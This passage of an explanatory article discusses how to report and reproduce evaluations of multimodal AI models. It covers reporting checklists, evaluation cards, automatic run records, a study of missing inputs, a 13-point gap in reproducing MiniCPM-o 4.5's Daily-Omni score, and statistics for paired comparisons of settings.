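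- The first three items identify the model: its exact version, the provider and means of access, and the dates of the test.
- Items 4 to 6 cover the reason for choosing that version over its larger or smaller siblings, the kind of claim the study makes, and any comparison with people or other systems.
- Items 7 to 11 cover reasoning mode, reasoning effort, tools, supporting software and prompting.
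- The last two cover sampling settings with the number of runs, and whether the conclusion fits the evidence.

One proposal is for journals to reject a paper without review if it omits the exact model version, the kind of claim or the reasoning mode. Stating all three takes about two sentences, by the proposal's estimate. The proposal isn't settled, because the checklist's separate specification would instead reject papers that omit the model version or the test date.

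Jahagirdar and colleagues propose a narrower, more technical evaluation card that accompanies a table of results and lists the models, datasets, inference backend, batch size, form of input, frame sampling, video decoder, resolution, temperature and prompt. They designed it after finding that the unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored higher in their own tests than the published scores of several methods meant to improve it. Suppose a team measures the original model at 53% with few frames and its improved version at 58%. If the original scores 65% with more frames, the team may have beaten it only at a weak setting. When Jahagirdar and colleagues ran such methods under identical settings, the gains were inconsistent across frame budgets.

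A person filling in either format may unknowingly list a setting that the software didn't apply. For example, Jahagirdar and colleagues found that the version of lmms-eval they examined let evaluators set a maximum number of frames, but its backends didn't enforce that maximum.

OmniEvaluator, a system from Lee and colleagues, avoids some of these errors by automatically saving a record of every run. The record contains the prompt template, generation settings, model revision, benchmark version and scoring settings, along with the raw replies, extracted answers and scores. Another user can load the record to repeat the run.

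The raw replies are especially useful when a score looks wrong. In Lee and colleagues' results, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13.3% on MMBench, a multiple-choice image benchmark, while the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 90.3%. The larger model is very unlikely to be that much worse at reading images, and its raw replies should show what went wrong.

| | VERSIO-AI checklist | Evaluation card | OmniEvaluator record |
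|---|---|---|---|
| Filled in by | Researchers | Researchers | Software |
| Kind of claim | Yes | No | No |
| Thinking mode | Yes | No | Saves any reasoning text returned |
| Number of frames | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Individual replies | No | No | Yes |

An automatic record can still be too vague. For example, the sampling entry in the MVBench record is only "uniform", which doesn't fix the position of the first frame. A record is also too long for most readers. It would be most reliable to generate a short card from the record and publish both, with a sentence about what the score is meant to measure, such as default behaviour or reachable ability.

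### A completed card

The card below describes an imaginary test of whether thinking helps a hybrid omni-modal model. Braces mark the one setting that varies. The last column shows which fields come from Jahagirdar and colleagues' card and which are additions.

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Effect of thinking mode with all other settings fixed | Added |
| Model | Model X, 8 billion parameters | Published card |
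| Revision and precision | Release 1.2, 16-bit weights | Added |
| Benchmark | 1,000 four-option questions about 600 videos | Published card |
| Backend and batch size | vLLM 0.25.0, batches of 8 | Published card |
| Input form | Video file | Published card |
| Frames | 64, evenly spaced over the whole video | Published card |
| Phase | Middle frame of each of 64 equal segments | Added |
| Decoder and resolution | torchcodec, at most 200,704 pixels per frame | Published card |
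| Sound | Full soundtrack, 16,000 measurements per second, placed alongside the matching frames | Added |
| Thinking mode | {off, on}, set explicitly for every run | Added |
| Temperature | 0.6 | Published card |
| Other sampling settings | Top-p 0.95, one run per question | Added |
| Token limit | 16,384, including reasoning | Added |
| Prompt | Video first, then the question, the options and "Answer with one letter." | Published card |
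| System prompt and tools | None | Added |
| Answer checker | Reads the letter after the end of the reasoning | Added |
| Unfinished answers | 3 with thinking off, 62 with thinking on, all counted as wrong | Added |
| Other unreadable answers | 5 with thinking off, 4 with thinking on, all counted as wrong | Added |
| Blind control | 30% with thinking off, 31% with thinking on | Added |
| Score | 60.0% with thinking off, 63.0% with thinking on | Added |

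Readers can use the counts of unfinished answers to apply a different scoring rule without rerunning the test. If unfinished answers are left out, the score is 60.2% (600 of 997) without thinking and 67.2% (630 of 938) with thinking. The apparent gain from thinking is 7.0 points instead of 3.0, but the two modes are no longer scored on the same questions.

A report needs to describe the sound input in as much detail as the frames. "Audio on" could mean the whole soundtrack, the first thirty seconds or a transcript, and a model might receive the sound alongside the matching frames or after all of them. That order could change the model's answer to a question about what someone was doing when a bell rang.

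### A study with nearly full disclosure

Javadov and colleagues report nearly enough detail for others to repeat their study of missing inputs. They withheld a picture or text from ten vision-language models, asked each model whether receiving it would change its answer, and then supplied it. When the models identified a film's genre from its poster or plot summary, adding the other changed a median of 70.1% of answers. On each of the study's four tasks, the models predicted a median of at most 9.6% of the changes.

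The models' default modes differ, so the researchers set the mode explicitly on every run. They kept the token limit at 8,192 throughout. For each reply they recorded the provider, an identifier, the cost and the number of reasoning tokens.

The researchers also fixed the provider and numerical precision of every open model they used online. Companies can serve the same model at different precisions without telling users, and a change in precision halfway through a test could look like an effect of the missing picture. OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose the precision of their models, so the researchers marked it as unknown.

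Stating each model's numerical precision can help readers question a result. Qwen3.5 35B-A3B ran at 8-bit precision, while the other open models ran at 16-bit. On a task about flow through a network, 44.0% of its replies had a readable answer but no readable statement about whether the input was sufficient. Qwen3.5 27B had no such failures. Lower precision is one possible cause, but readers couldn't have suspected it if the study had given only the models' names. The researchers read the failed replies and found that the model had written the right kind of word without the required label, so a more flexible checker could have recovered many of them.

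Javadov and colleagues sort every reply into one of six outcomes. It can fall into a loop, run out of tokens, fail because of a provider error, end in a refusal, finish without a readable answer, or be usable. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5 9B on the film task when it also had to describe how it used the inputs:

| Outcome | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Ran out of tokens | 1.7% | 48.8% |
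| Fell into a loop | 1.4% | 28.9% |
| Finished but unreadable | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Usable | 95.9% | 22.3% |

With thinking on, more than three quarters of the model's replies never reached an answer, so an evaluator who counted only unreadable replies would wrongly conclude that thinking improved the model's formatting. Javadov and colleagues therefore also give the unreadable replies as a share of the finished ones. Where the software couldn't detect loops, they write "n/a" instead of zero, because some of those replies may have looped too.

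The researchers print all 23 prompts, which reveals a possible weakness in the study. When an input was missing, they instructed the model to repeat its answer if the missing input wouldn't change it. This instruction could make a model less likely to predict a change. The researchers tested other wordings on two models, and removing the instruction raised the median predicted change on the film task from 10.3% to 32.0%. Real changes still outnumbered predicted ones in 52 of 64 comparisons, so the main finding mostly held.

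To measure how much scores vary between identical runs, Javadov and colleagues ran one condition three times. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores were 0.3584, 0.3553 and 0.3573, so they ignore any difference smaller than 0.005. That threshold may be too low for other parts of the study. It comes from one small model and 41 examples in direct mode, where rounding changes fewer replies than in long reasoning.

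### A reproduction that fell 13 points short

OpenBMB's omni-modal model MiniCPM-o 4.5 has a published score of 80.2% on Daily-Omni, a benchmark of questions about videos with sound. vLLM-Omni's *MiniCPM-o 4.5 Daily-Omni accuracy ~66.75% vs paper/HF ~80.2%* (2026), a bug report that a user opened on July 22, describes an attempt to reproduce that score with vLLM-Omni, a program for running omni-modal models. The rerun got 799 of 1,197 questions right (66.75%), 161 fewer than a score of 80.2% would require. Its standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, so chance can't plausibly explain the gap.

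The user gives the full commands, including a temperature of 0, a limit of 512 tokens and thinking switched off. Every request succeeded, and every reply contained a letter from A to D. The score had risen from about 33% in earlier runs, some of them incomplete or misconfigured, to 66.75% after fixes to how the software handled the model's audio and arranged its input, so input handling had a very large effect.

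The errors weren't spread evenly:

| Question type | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events | 175 of 306 | 57.2% |
| Matching sounds to pictures | 142 of 238 | 59.7% |
| Understanding context | 123 of 193 | 63.7% |
| Comparison | 100 of 131 | 76.3% |
| Reasoning | 135 of 175 | 77.1% |
| Inference | 124 of 154 | 80.5% |

The user suspects that the software lines up the sound and pictures differently than OpenBMB's own test does. The pattern fits that explanation, but these questions may also be the hardest for the model under any settings. Only a breakdown of the official result could distinguish the two explanations.

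The totals suggest that a timing fault is only part of the explanation. If the 161 missing answers all came from the first two question types, the official run must have answered 478 of those 544 questions correctly, or 88%, which is higher than the rerun's score on any question type. If some also came from the questions about context, the official accuracy on the three types together would be 82%, which is more plausible.

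The bug report was still listed as open, without a confirmed cause. It suggests many of the checks below. The order here puts first the ones that cost least or rule out most:

1. Confirm that both scores come from the same model revision, precision, thinking mode and version of the questions. The model's name doesn't settle this, because the model card, OpenBMB's *MiniCPM-o 4.5*, offers compressed versions in 16 sizes and lists several programs for running them.
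2. Read and rescore the saved replies. Finding a letter in every reply doesn't mean that the checker found the right one.
3. Run OpenBMB's own test code on about 200 of the same questions. If it scores about 80%, the difference lies in vLLM-Omni or its settings. If it scores about 67%, the published result probably depends on something that OpenBMB's code and description leave out.
4. Compare the prompts. The rerun used a system prompt in the style of Qwen's, which may not suit MiniCPM-o.
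5. Compare the frames that reach the model, including their number, timing and resolution.
6. Check that the whole soundtrack reaches the model in the right order, then test with pictures alone, sound alone and both. If removing the sound hardly changes the score, the model may not be receiving it properly. Audio options need checking too. In OpenBMB's *Fix audio placeholder length mismatch for merged audio inputs*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, one reply explains that an option for merging audio is meant for a particular kind of streaming and may not suit other uses.
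7. Change the number of simultaneous requests last, because batch size barely affected one-letter scores in the tests by Jahagirdar and colleagues.

A sample of 200 questions is enough for the third check because the gap is large. If the two programs disagree on a fifth of the questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 3 points, so a real gap of 13 points would be easy to detect.

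The user should change one setting at a time, and shouldn't stop just because the total reaches 80.2%. Two wrong settings can cancel out, for example if too few frames lower the score and a lenient checker raises it. Comparing the answers to individual questions would be a much stronger check. The 66.75% score may still accurately measure what people get from this version of vLLM-Omni with these settings, even if it understates what the model can do.

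### Comparing two settings on the same questions

Individual answers also make it possible to measure a small difference more precisely. In the imaginary test on the card, turning thinking on raised the score from 60.0% to 63.0%. Behind those totals are four groups of questions:

| | Thinking right | Thinking wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Direct right | 520 | 80 |
| Direct wrong | 110 | 290 |

The 520 questions that both modes got right and the 290 that both got wrong don't contribute to the difference. Let b be the number of questions that turn right, c the number that turn wrong, and n the total. Then

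gain = (b − c)/n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Here the gain is (110 − 80)/1,000, or 3.0 points, and the standard error is √189.1/1,000, or about 1.4 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gain, from about 0.3 to 5.7 points. Thinking therefore probably helps on questions like these, but the benefit could be very small.

If a report gives only the two totals, readers can't do this calculation and have to treat the scores as if they came from separate sets of questions. The standard error is then 2.2 points and the interval runs from −1.3 to 7.3, so the same data would seem compatible with thinking being slightly harmful.

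The number of changed answers matters as much as the gain. All three results below are gains of 3.0 points on 1,000 questions:

| Turn right | Turn wrong | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 1.6 to 4.4 |
| 110 | 80 | 0.3 to 5.7 |
| 310 | 280 | −1.8 to 7.8 |

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but several may be about the same video, and a model that misses a key event in it may get them all wrong. In the extreme case, where questions come in pairs that always change together, the 1,000 questions carry only as much information as 500. The interval then widens to between −0.8 and 6.8 points and no longer excludes zero.

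To allow for this, an evaluator can resample whole videos. A program draws 600 videos at random from the original 600, allowing repeats, and recalculates the gain from their questions. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. Readers can do this only if the published file identifies the video for each question.

When the model samples its answers, running each question several times makes the comparison more precise. For each question, the evaluator averages the results within each mode and subtracts one average from the other. If s is the standard deviation of these differences across the n questions, the standard error of the gain is s/√n. Counting every run as a new question instead would make the test look much larger than it is.

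The file should also give the reason for each wrong answer. Suppose that, of the 80 questions that went from right to wrong, the model ran out of tokens while thinking on 45 and chose the wrong option on 35. A higher token limit might recover some of the 45 but would not help with the 35.
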